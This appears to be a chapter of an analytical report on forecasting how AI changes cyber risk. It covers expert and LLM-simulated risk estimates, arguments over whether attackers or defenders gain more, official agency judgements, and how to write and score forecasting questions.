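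Some individual answers were odd. One expert gave a figure for a world with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. Experts whose best guesses were further from the group's average tended to give wider ranges, but the correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were evidently confident in views that few others shared.

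### Language models as simulated experts

A study like this takes weeks or months for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used only simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, including a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst, and had it reason through each estimate in character. They ran only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

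The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, which allows a direct comparison with the nine people. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage each at half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the human one. The actual human estimates of AI's effect on total risk were higher than the simulated ones, in places by more than a factor of ten.

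The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the people did, and their estimates of total risk gave less weight to extreme outcomes. This probably reflects a lack of variety more than real knowledge, because all five were the same language model. One persona's description called for "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", which may have lowered the results somewhat but doesn't explain why the gap was so much larger for quantities than for probabilities.

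Another warning sign is that the simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI. The prompt had stated that this AI could do everything the less capable one could, so the answers were inconsistent.

Simulated panels are cheap enough to cover thousands of estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes a fuller version, in which the personas share their reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The simulated experts' agreement with people on probabilities is encouraging, but it comes from one scenario and nine people, who may themselves be wrong. For now, simulated estimates seem more useful for choosing which factors a human panel should study than for replacing the panel.

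### What the nine risk models found

Murray and colleagues calculated harm at two levels of AI ability. The "state of the art" level represents the best scores they had in October 2025, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" level represents AI that can do all the tasks in both benchmarks.

The BountyBench score was awkward to convert into a level of ability. The researchers ranked the 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best agent had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others. It had actually solved two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The experts were therefore judging a somewhat different agent from the real one.

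The next table shows the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario. The first number in each cell is the most likely value, and the range in brackets covers the middle 90% of 100,000 Monte Carlo samples.

| | State of the art | Saturated |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
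| Annual harm | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

At the state-of-the-art level, the top of the range for annual harm is about 200 times the bottom. The ranges for the two levels also overlap almost completely, so the results are weak evidence about how much harm differs between them.

The $103 million here is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their similarity does not show that AI made no difference. The baseline is the product of the most likely values, whereas the $103 million is the most common result of the sampling, which is much lower than that product would be. Multiplying the most likely values in all three cases gives a fairer comparison, with about $104 million without AI (using the unrounded damage figure), $260 million at the state of the art and $590 million at saturation. On this basis, AI multiplies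 harm by about 2.5 and 5.7 respectively. These figures are rough, and the human experts expected larger increases.

State-of-the-art AI increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at writing personalised emails and gathering information about victims. Benchmark saturation raised the estimates further. The main cause of the increase varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts. AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones.

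In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. However, part of the decrease was an artefact of the ranges they gave. For quantities, the researchers used a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

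Suppose a baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 49. Its mean is 15. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10 and estimated harm drops by a third. The simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges like this, so the same artefact may also have reduced the increases in other scenarios. This makes the count of seven out of nine uncertain.

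### From a projected score to a forecast

Once experts have linked levels of ability to a factor, a forecaster can estimate how capable AI will be on a given date and look up the corresponding value. For example, suppose that the best AI available to criminals can reliably solve the 42-minute puzzle from the pilot, and that the length of puzzle it can solve doubles every 4.7 months. After a year, it can solve puzzles of:

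42 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 247 minutes

That is about the level of the 244-minute puzzle, so the average estimate of the gang's chance of success rises from 36% to 48%. If nothing else changes, expected harm grows by about 35%. With a doubling time of 8 months, the AI reaches only about 119 minutes, and the chance of success stays at around 35%. (This is only an illustration, because AISI's doubling times refer to how long tasks take an expert, not the fastest team in a contest.)

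In this example, the choice of doubling time changes the forecast by 13 percentage points, while the choice between groups A and B changes it by 22 to 27 points. Better projections of benchmark scores would therefore help less than finding out which group was right about what the puzzles mean. Murray and colleagues similarly argued that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and recommended tests closer to the real attack step, such as uplift studies.

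### Where the forecast breaks

The estimate cannot rise once AI can solve the hardest task in the benchmark. In the example, AI reaches that task, a 330-minute puzzle, after 14 months at the faster rate. The best models have saturated Cybench, so a risk model that depends on it would now give the same estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the newer model is much better at attacking networks. In the summary *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's researchers describe their reliance on two benchmarks as probably their main limitation. They are working on adding cyber ranges and incident data.

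Experts also had to imagine situations nobody had experienced. In 2025, no criminal had an AI system that could saturate Cybench, and the human experts' estimates for the saturated level had the heaviest tails. Criminals can now download much stronger open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Asking the same nine experts again would show how much their estimates change now that they can draw on experience.

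Treating factors as independent can also distort the total. Suppose an attack has two steps, half of all companies have weak security and half have strong security. Each step works 80% of the time against the weak companies and 20% of the time against the strong ones. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of completing both. The correct answer is:

(0.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 34%

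The averages mislead because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably facing a weak company. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for each step's chance of success given that the previous step worked. They also draw all the factors in each sample from the same expert, so the answers of someone who expects AI to matter a lot stay together. But they don't model how factors affect one another. For example, a higher success rate would make attacks more profitable, which should attract more gangs.

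Murray and colleagues also left out defenders' use of AI, reasoning that attackers would probably adopt AI sooner. That may be reasonable for a short period, but the omission can change the result a lot. If defenders' AI brought the success rate in the first invented example back down from 8% to 5%, annual harm would be $108 million instead of $172.8 million, and the marginal risk would fall by more than half, to $58 million. The researchers also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, so good safeguards would reduce the estimates further.

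Other omissions could make the estimates too low. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, which may not account properly for a rare attack that costs billions. The method also works poorly for completely new types of attack, because multiplying a baseline of zero always gives zero. The nine totals don't add up to the world's cyber risk, because the scenarios are too narrow and leave out too much.

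### Why publish such uncertain numbers?

Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They present the results as illustrations rather than forecasts, though they think the comparisons can help set priorities. They argue that publishing the numbers still helps experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Two people who both say that AI "significantly" increases ransomware may not notice that one expects 12 groups and the other 50. Once they notice, they can look for evidence on how many new groups have formed.

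They also point to nuclear power. *WASH-1400*, a 1975 US study, was the first to apply probabilities systematically to reactor safety. It drew heavy criticism, and the regulator rejected some of its findings in 1979. But it had identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident later that year developed from such faults.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that it would be more accurate to describe the AI system to experts and ask them to estimate the total annual damage. The experts could then account for defenders' reactions and surges in profitable attacks. The commenter also worried that narrow questions about individual steps hide uncertainty, since experts can agree on every step and still reject the organisers' way of combining them. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are more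 likely to have the same scenario in mind, and that the answers help show which factors cause the harm. But they conceded that combining the answers might lose any accuracy gained, and they hope to try both approaches.

Asking experts for both a direct estimate of harm and estimates of the separate factors seems right. If a panel's direct estimate is $1 billion and its answers on the factors imply $200 million, either the risk model lacks something the experts consider important or the experts haven't thought through what their answers imply. The organisers can ask them which it is.

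A second project converted tests of AI's cyber abilities into damage estimates for worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports that the median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small and the evidence was fragmentary. The experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most, so a developer would need more than the damage estimate to decide what to do.

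## Combining the evidence to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more

SaferAI's risk models leave out defenders' use of AI, so they cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. A forecaster has to combine evidence about both sides to judge the offence–defence balance, meaning which side a change helps more and by how much.

### Why the scores cannot be subtracted

Whether AI appears better at attack or defence depends on which patching test is used. Potter and colleagues report that in 2025, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of the flaws in BountyBench, while the best agents patched more than 90%. On those scores, defence appears to lead by over 22 points. But on SecCodePLT, a stricter patching test, top agents passed less than 30% of the time. Using that score instead puts attack ahead by more than 37 points.

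Equal scores can also have very unequal consequences. Suppose the dental practice's booking software has 30 flaws, and the software company's AI finds and fixes 90% of them. Three remain. If a criminal's AI has a 50% chance of finding each one, it finds at least one with a probability of:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

Subtraction gives the defenders a 40-point lead, but the criminal will probably get in.

Attackers can use an exploit immediately, but defenders benefit from a patch only once somebody installs it. No benchmark in the 2025 map tested installing patches, so subtracting one side's scores from the other's leaves out a step that much of the defenders' gain depends on.

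### The window between exploit and patch

A better comparison measures both sides in the same unit, such as days. An organisation is exposed to a known flaw from the moment attackers have a working exploit until it installs the patch. Suppose, as before, that half of the dental practices still without the patch install it every h days, and that attackers have an exploit E days after the company publishes it. The average time a practice spends exposed is:

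average exposure = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−E/h)

Here h / ln 2 is the average time a practice takes to install the patch, and 2^(−E/h) is the share of practices that still lack it when the exploit is ready.

| Exploit ready after | Half of the remaining practices install every | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 20 days | 14.4 days |
| 1 day | 20 days | 27.9 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 13.5 days |
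| 1 day | 5 days | 6.3 days |

In this invented example, attackers who work twenty times faster nearly double the exposure, but practices that install patches twice as fast cancel the increase. The attackers also have little more to gain from speed, because even an instant exploit would raise the exposure only from 27.9 to 28.9 days. The practices can still reduce it almost to zero by patching faster.

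Attackers can do better by finding the flaw first. If they have an exploit 30 days before the patch comes out, every practice is exposed for those 30 days too, and the average exposure rises to 58.9 days. The software company can prevent this by using AI to find the flaw before it sells the software. AI can therefore help either side at the start, but near the end the outcome depends mostly on practices installing the patch.

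Unfortunately, installation is hard to speed up. Somebody has to test the patch, resolve conflicts with other software, roll it out and check that everything still works, as Potter and colleagues point out. Some old systems never get a patch at all, so their exposure lasts until somebody replaces them. AI can even add to the work by finding more flaws, as the record patch counts of 2026 suggest. If the practice's IT contractor can deal with 40 updates a month and 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a month however quickly the company wrote them. (Many companies bundle fixes together, so the number of patches overstates the number of updates.)

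The window also depends on who installs the update. If the company ran the booking software on its own servers, it could update every practice at once, perhaps within hours. AI could then favour the defenders of online services but favour attackers against organisations that run their own software, a difference that a single verdict for all defenders would hide.

### The verdict for attackers

Potter and colleagues checked whether the benchmarks, the literature and the survey pointed in the same direction, then used two arguments to explain why. They did not use a formula to combine the three methods. They concluded that AI would probably benefit attackers more in the short term, and that the balance might gradually shift towards defenders.

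The literature review and the survey support this verdict more directly than the benchmarks do. The review found that AI is widely used for attacks but much less for fixing flaws, and the experts' balance scores leaned towards attackers over two years. The benchmark map has more entries for defence (24) than for attack (16), and it supports the verdict mainly through its empty row for deploying fixes. Potter and colleagues explain the shortage of tests for developing and deploying fixes by the fact that AI is not yet widely involved in those steps, which the literature review had already found. The lack of deployment tests could equally mean that deployment is difficult to simulate.

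Their first argument is that attackers can reuse most defensive tools. They call such pairs of uses equivalence classes.

| Defensive use | How an attacker could reuse it |
|---|---|
| Trial break-ins | Plan a real attack on the same system |
| Searching for vulnerabilities | Find flaws in software that people already use |
| Detecting attacks | Adjust malicious software until the detector misses it |
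| Reproducing a flaw | Build an exploit for it |
| Writing patches | Write malicious software |
| Installing and configuring software automatically | Install malicious software automatically |

This argument explains why defensive research can help criminals, but it does not show that they gain more than defenders. Defenders can reuse offensive tools too. A company can use an exploit-writing agent to learn which of its 200 reported flaws are dangerous and fix those first. If both sides have the same tools, any advantage must come from something else, such as permission to use them on a given system. An agent that installs patches already has permission to change the practice's server, whereas a criminal with the same agent must first get that permission.

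Potter and colleagues also argue that failure harms attackers much less than defenders. A criminal whose exploit fails can try again or move on to another target. A detection system that misses one attack may let in an intruder, and its false alarms can interrupt legitimate work.

An invented calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an attempt on a dental practice costs a gang $50 and a success brings in $50,000. The gang breaks even if its agent succeeds one time in a thousand. Now suppose an agent can install a patch immediately at the practice instead of waiting for the contractor. This reduces the chance of a $200,000 break-in by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $200. But a bad patch stops bookings and costs $8,000. The agent is worth using only if it fails less often than:

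$200 / $8,000 = 2.5%

The attackers' agent has to succeed at least 0.1% of the time to be useful, and the defenders' agent at least 97.5% of the time. A model that improves from 1% to 50% reliability therefore helps the attackers a great deal but is still useless to the defenders.

Martin reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made a similar argument in September 2026. Chismon pointed out that attackers get a clear signal when they succeed, such as malware making contact with its operators, and that automated tools work well with such signals. Defenders often have no equivalent, since a quiet night on the network could mean that a new firewall rule worked or that nobody attacked. They also act on live systems, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He added that a botched defence might look much like an attack to some board members,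 except that they can't confront the attacker.

This argument is strong for mass crime, where there is always another target. It is weaker for a spy agency that wants to stay inside one ministry for years, because a failed attempt could alert the ministry or reveal a valuable exploit. Defenders can also accept a less reliable agent when its mistakes are easy to reverse. If the practice could undo a bad patch within an hour at a cost of $800, the agent in the example could fail up to 25% of the time and still be worth using. Reversibility is one of five factors in the NCSC's framework for judging the risk of automating a defence, along with reach, impact, criticality and predictability. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts.

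Potter and colleagues also hypothesize that attackers and defenders may find different flaws because AI's output is partly random. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which a company finds and fixes 40 and a gang finds 20. If both always find the easiest ones, the company has fixed every flaw the gang knows about. If both search at random, the company has fixed only about 8 of the gang's 20, leaving about 12 that the gang can still exploit. Researchers could test the hypothesis by running several models on the same code and counting how many of the same flaws they find.

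### The case for defenders

Defenders can get the best AI before most attackers do. For example, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Open-weight models have recently taken 4 to 7 months to catch up with closed ones. Defenders can fix many flaws in that time, and a fix made before criminals have the model permanently removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. But the advantage lasts only as long as the delay. The National Academies consider controlled access a way to gain time, and doubt that it will last because AI technology spreads so quickly around the world. Early access helps the practice only indirectly, through the software company.

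Ownership gives defenders a more durable advantage. Martin reports that the NCSC's 2026 annual review concluded that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who "own or operate the environment, can instrument it, can change it". The booking company has the source code, knows how the program is supposed to behave and can run any test. Criminals often have to work from the finished program or guess from outside, and every probe risks detection. Defenders can also change the system itself, for example by removing the public booking page from a server that stores patient records.

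The British government has some early evidence that this can work. It planned Project DROMOS as a four-week pilot of using AI to find weaknesses in its own networks, then expanded the pilot into live systems. According to Martin, the project found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities," but that figure does not show how many were real or how many the government fixed.

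Large defenders have more money and computing power than most criminals. Experts in the survey by Potter and colleagues added that defensive systems will learn from billions of interactions with attackers. One fix can also protect every customer, while a gang has to break into each one separately. However, criminals profit directly from an attack, while a defender's security spending competes with the organisation's other priorities. One respondent noted that even a fully automatic defence would have costs or conflict with somebody's interests.

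Safer design could eventually make the largest difference because it removes whole types of flaw. Memory-safe programming languages prevent many of the mistakes that let an attacker take over a program, and privilege separation limits what an attacker can reach from one compromised part. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a specified property, but it has required too much work for most software. The proofs for seL4, a small operating system core, took tens of person-years. If AI greatly reduces that work, companies could rule out certain attacks instead of rushing to patch the flaws that allow them. They would still have to replace old programs, and a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify.

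About 29% of respondents expected defenders to gain more even within two years, although the share among similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 45%. One of them thought AI's current direction suited defenders better because any application is open to them, presumably meaning that they can use AI without having to evade safeguards. Most attacks use ordinary weaknesses, and AI could correct many of these without exceptional ability. This is probably the best argument against the short-term verdict, because it only requires organisations to use what they already have, rather than new kinds of software or better AI.

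Organisations are often slow to adopt AI tools for defence, and hasty adoption has its own risks. The National Academies warn that these tools may create new vulnerabilities in the systems they are supposed to protect. The argument that defenders will gain more is therefore much stronger for a bank or a cloud provider than for a dental practice, and stronger over ten years than over two. These differences are consistent with the claim that attackers will gain more at first, but they limit how widely it applies.

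### Do three methods amount to three pieces of evidence?

Agreement between methods is persuasive only if they could have disagreed. Forecasters can calculate how much agreement is worth by using odds. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how much likelier it is if the claim is true than if it is false, and for independent findings:

final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that attackers gain more than defenders start at 1 to 1, and that each of three findings is three times as likely if attackers do gain more.

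| Relationship between the findings | Final odds | Probability that attackers gain more |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Two are independent and one is a repeat | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| All three are the same finding repeated | 3 to 1 | 75% |

At 96% a forecaster would be wrong one time in 28, and at 75% one time in four. (If each finding were only twice as likely, the range would be from 67% to 89%.)

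The three methods of Potter and colleagues share several sources. Members of the team had helped build some of the benchmarks, including Cybench, CyberGym and SecCodePLT, the only benchmark they list for the last two steps of an attack. Five researchers chose the papers for the review, and the team recruited survey respondents through its own professional networks. The respondents had probably read many of the same papers and may have written some of them. People who work together tend to know the same results and think the same problems are important, so they are likely to make similar mistakes even when they choose evidence honestly.

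Some evidence also appears more than once. Potter and colleagues cite CyberGym, BountyBench, Cybench and SecCodePLT in both the benchmark analysis and the literature review. They also cite one source, about AI agents finding and fixing bugs in the database engine SQLite, as real-world evidence for both the weaponisation step of an attack and the development of fixes by defenders. The agents were competing in a defensive contest, so the source is a good example of a reusable tool but not evidence that any attacker used one.

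The benchmark analysis may provide almost no evidence. If researchers would have found the same missing tests whether attackers or defenders were gaining more, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. The other two methods overlap only partly, since some practitioners must have drawn on incidents they had seen themselves. With the illustrative ratio of 3, the probability that attackers are gaining more would then be between 75% and 90%. That still favours attackers, but much less strongly than the phrase "three methods agree" suggests.

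Evidence from outside the team would be more useful than a fourth method from the same team. For example, insurers could report which steps of real attacks involved AI, or a separate group could choose the benchmarks without seeing the review. The 2026 survey of national security practitioners recruited its respondents separately, and a majority of its cyber respondents also expected attackers to gain more. But they had seen much of the same news as everyone else, so their answers were not fully independent.

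### What official panels concluded

The NCSC has repeatedly assessed how AI affects the threat from attackers, so its judgments can be compared over time. Its analysts use the British intelligence profession's probability yardstick, which assigns a range to each phrase. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" about 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35%, and a "remote chance" at most 5%. Analysts who call something a "realistic possibility" therefore think it has at most an even chance of happening.

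The table compares NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) with judgements the agency published in 2026. The first 2026 judgement comes from NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review. The others come from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Constantin (2026) in *NCSC annual review*, and Martin.

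| Subject | 2024 edition, to 2025 | 2025 edition, to 2027 | 2026 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks overall | AI "almost certainly" increases their volume and impact | AI "almost certainly" makes parts of them more effective, so they become more frequent and intense | AI "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Limited uplift, "highly likely" only for groups that are already capable | "Highly likely" to be the most significant AI development | By 2028, attackers "likely" to use AI on known flaws in old technology, at scale |
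| Advanced uses | "Unlikely" before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" | By 2028, China, Russia and other states "highly likely" to use AI routinely |
| Defence | Offsets some of the threat, by an unknown amount | "Almost certainly" a divide between systems that keep pace and many that don't | Defenders keep a structural advantage if they invest |

The main change is in how the analysts expected AI to help attackers. In 2024 they thought it would mainly help them deceive people, by writing convincing emails without the usual mistakes. By 2025 they thought it would help most with finding and exploiting flaws. Defenders also had less time to patch. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that the time between a security update and attacks on unpatched systems was already falling, and in 2025 that the time from disclosure to exploitation was down to days. By December 2026 it was asking organisations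 to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

The analysts also became less confident that progress would be gradual. The 2024 edition assumed no major breakthrough in transformative AI, but warned that one could significantly affect malware and zero-day exploits. The 2025 edition warned that "Technical surprise is likely." KBY Technologies reports that at the start of December 2026, after OpenAI's models solved AISI's hardest network, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says this progress changes the risk for all organisations.

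The probability wording for attacks overall weakened from "almost certainly" in 2024 and 2025 to "highly likely" in 2026, even though the models had improved enormously. The analysts may not have become less sure, because the earlier statements concerned attacks and the later one concerned how attackers work. The 2025 edition gave a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if security measures lagged or stayed the same, so this was a warning about inaction rather than a general forecast.

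The 2024 edition also has a table of uplift for different attackers, in which "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift". The table lists a moderate uplift for novices in malware and exploits, from a low base. But in the text, the NCSC expects any limited uplift in these areas to be confined to groups that are already capable. A forecaster who quoted only the table would give a different impression of the NCSC's view than one who quoted only the text.

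In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement. They warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The quoted sentence is about how long a risk assessment stays valid, although the headline suggests a forecast that attacks are months away. Martin notes that the agencies expected AI to transform both attack and defence. Neither article reports a probability or a verdict on which side would gain more, so the statement is better evidence of urgency than of the balance between attackers and defenders.

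The US National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term by shortening the main stages of an attack and making sophisticated exploits easier. This judgement comes from a rapid expert consultation, which they describe as containing no formal findings or recommendations. In the longer term, they think continuous AI-driven defence could shift the balance towards defenders if investment and coordination are sustained. They compare the present with the years around 2000, when organisations connected computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Security improved after serious incidents led to better software practices, regulation and insurance. If the comparison holds, the shift towards defenders will depend on incentives as well as technology, and could come only after considerable damage.

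These panels are not independent of one another either. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, one of the agencies in the Five Eyes alliance, and the National Academies cite Potter and colleagues. But the NCSC's analysts have classified intelligence, which may include attacks that nobody has reported publicly. Their agreement is therefore more valuable than another review of the same papers, though outsiders cannot check how much a judgement relies on that intelligence.

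### What to do when sources disagree

In September 2026 an NCSC official argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, but in November the same agency said in a review that defenders had the structural advantage. A forecaster should first check the dates of the evidence, because it may be much older than the publication. The November review covers the year to 31 August, so its incident totals exclude incidents from the autumn.

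The next thing to check is whether each source is about capability, use, success or harm.

| Claim | Evidence from | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI is in wider use for attack than for defence (Potter and colleagues) | 2021 to August 2025 | Use |
| Defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Chismon) | September 2026 | Use |
| Attacks have not risen in line with patches (Martin) | June to September 2026 | Use and success |
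| Defenders keep a structural advantage if they invest (NCSC) | Judgement of November 2026 | Potential capability and use |

These claims are compatible. Chismon describes what defenders can safely automate today, and the annual review describes what they could do with investment and discipline. Attackers can also have better opportunities without having used most of them yet. Data on successful attacks don't measure how much AI contributed. Most successful attacks in the NCSC's review still used familiar methods, and Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with public-facing applications, phishing, valid accounts or remote services. An attacker could use AI for any of these, so the figure doesn't show that AI had little effect.

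When a disagreement remains, the forecaster should narrow the verdict and state what would change it. The evidence supports a claim such as "AI will probably help attackers more than defenders until 2028 against organisations that install their own patches", but not with the same confidence about large cloud providers or about 2035. The verdict should move towards defenders if small organisations start to let AI install urgent patches without approval and their average exposure falls even as exploits appear sooner. It should move further towards attackers if exploits regularly appear before patches, or if the number of victims among organisations that use AI for defence rises faster than it did before they adopted it. If the expected rise in break-ins has not begun by the end of 2027, after allowing for late discoveries, the forecaster should ask whether attackers' capability was ever the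 main limit on the number of attacks.

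## Asking for probabilities and scoring forecasts against events

If a forecaster writes that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders until 2028, people can still argue in 2028 about whether that came true. A probability for a specific event is easier to check. Once the outcomes of enough such events are known, people can also compare which forecasters or methods were more accurate.

### Writing a question that somebody can settle

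A good forecasting question specifies an event, a threshold, a date, a source, and a rule for deciding whether AI played a part. Together these form the resolution criterion, which is fixed in advance and used to decide whether the event happened. The table shows a vague worry about dental practices rewritten as such a question.

| Part | Vague version | Version that somebody can settle |
|---|---|---|
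| Event | Gangs hit small practices | One gang locks patient records at medical or dental practices in the UK |
| Threshold | Lots of them | At least 100 practices within 30 days |
| Date | Soon | Before 1 January 2028 |
| Source | Everyone will know | A public NCSC report, published by 30 June 2028 |
| AI's part | Because of AI | The report states that the gang used AI to find the flaw or write the exploit |

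The source has six extra months because investigators rarely finish before the attackers do.

Forecasters who expect the same events can give different probabilities if a question is loosely worded. In 2023 the public forecasting site Metaculus posted *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some important way*, a question about the period before 2025. The headline alone does not make clear whether a gang that used a chatbot to write its ransom notes would count. The 132 forecasters ended at 0.4%, and the question resolved no.

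At the other extreme, a question on the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025), a forecasting platform that has since closed, depended on the "Total Victims" figure for August 2025 in one named monthly ransomware report. Forecasters had past figures to work from, such as 449 victims in August 2024, and there was almost no room to dispute the answer, but the total doesn't show what effect AI had.

The rule for deciding whether an attack counts as AI-enabled is the hardest part to write. Accepting any credible report that calls the attack AI-enabled is easy to apply, but security companies have reasons to use the label freely. Requiring a report that names the step AI performed would exclude most attacks, because incident reports usually omit this detail. Requiring proof that the attack would not have happened without AI makes the question impossible to settle.

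Conditional questions come closer to measuring marginal risk. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked for the probability that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 if the ability to develop the necessary exploits were widely available. But nobody can score the answer unless the condition comes true.

Even a carefully worded question can fail on a technicality. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI dropped that category during the year, so the question had no answer. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and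 Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both. Asking several questions about the same worry, each with a slightly different threshold, makes it less likely that a technicality decides the result.

When no outside source can resolve a forecasting question, organisers can let a panel's later judgement settle it. Readers may then mistake a forecast of what the panel will say for a forecast of what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report it had presented in *Introducing LEAP* because of a framing error with a question of this type.

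### A question about attacks on infrastructure

In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened the question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). Its rules required AI use, attribution to a state actor and significant disruption, all before 1 July 2026.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| AI's part | Attackers used AI substantially. A credible report that calls the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-assisted" or similar is enough |
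| Attacker | A G20 government, a major security or technology company, or a recognised cybersecurity agency links the attack to a state |
| Harm | Measurable disruption to critical infrastructure, such as an outage of two hours or losses above $1 million |
| Place | Any of the 19 individual countries in the G20 |
| Not counted | Pure espionage, blocked attacks, and shutdowns made only as a precaution |

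The rules on AI and harm are generous. An AI-written phishing email could satisfy the first, and a two-hour outage at a hospital might satisfy the second. The exclusions are stricter. They would rule out the Chinese spying campaign that used Claude Code, however much of it AI carried out, and precautionary shutdowns like those at Japanese banks during the PHP emergency. An attack on Germany's electricity grid could count, but the same attack on Poland's could not.

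Both the attack and its attribution had to happen by the deadline, and the organisers resolved the question on the day it closed. If an attack happened in May but investigators linked it to a state only in August, the question would have resolved as no. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20% chance of a disruptive state attack involving AI, a 50% chance that somebody would attribute it in time, and a 50% chance that the reports would mention AI. The right forecast would be 5%. A forecaster could therefore give a low probability on a question like this and still be fairly worried about the event itself.

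Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts, or about five each. The archive plots the crowd's combined probability day by day. The final probability was 4%, and the question resolved no.

Probabilities on such questions should fall as the deadline approaches, even if nobody becomes less worried. If the risk is the same every day, the chance that the event happens in the time left is:

chance remaining = 1 − (1 − starting chance)^(days left / total days)

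The question was open for 194 days. A forecaster who started at 15% should have been down to 2% with 24 days left, and below 0.1% on the last day. The final forecast of 4% is oddly high by this standard. Some people had probably stopped updating their forecasts, or they thought the organisers might still count an attack that had already happened.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome:

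Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Some platforms add the squared errors for yes and no, which doubles all the scores. The table shows the scores of two invented forecasters on the RAND question.

| Forecast | Score if no | Score if yes |
|---|---|---|
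| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the average score is:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't affect the second term, which reflects luck. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so neither exaggerating nor hedging improves the score on average.

The question resolved no, so the forecaster who said 2% scored better than the one who said 15%. This is very weak evidence that 2% was the better forecast, because "no" had a probability of 98% under one forecast and 85% under the other, a likelihood ratio of only 1.15. A "yes" would have favoured the 15% forecast by 7.5 to 1. If 15% were the correct probability for each of ten separate questions, there would still be a one in five chance that none of the events happened, and the forecaster who said 2% would then score better on all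 ten.

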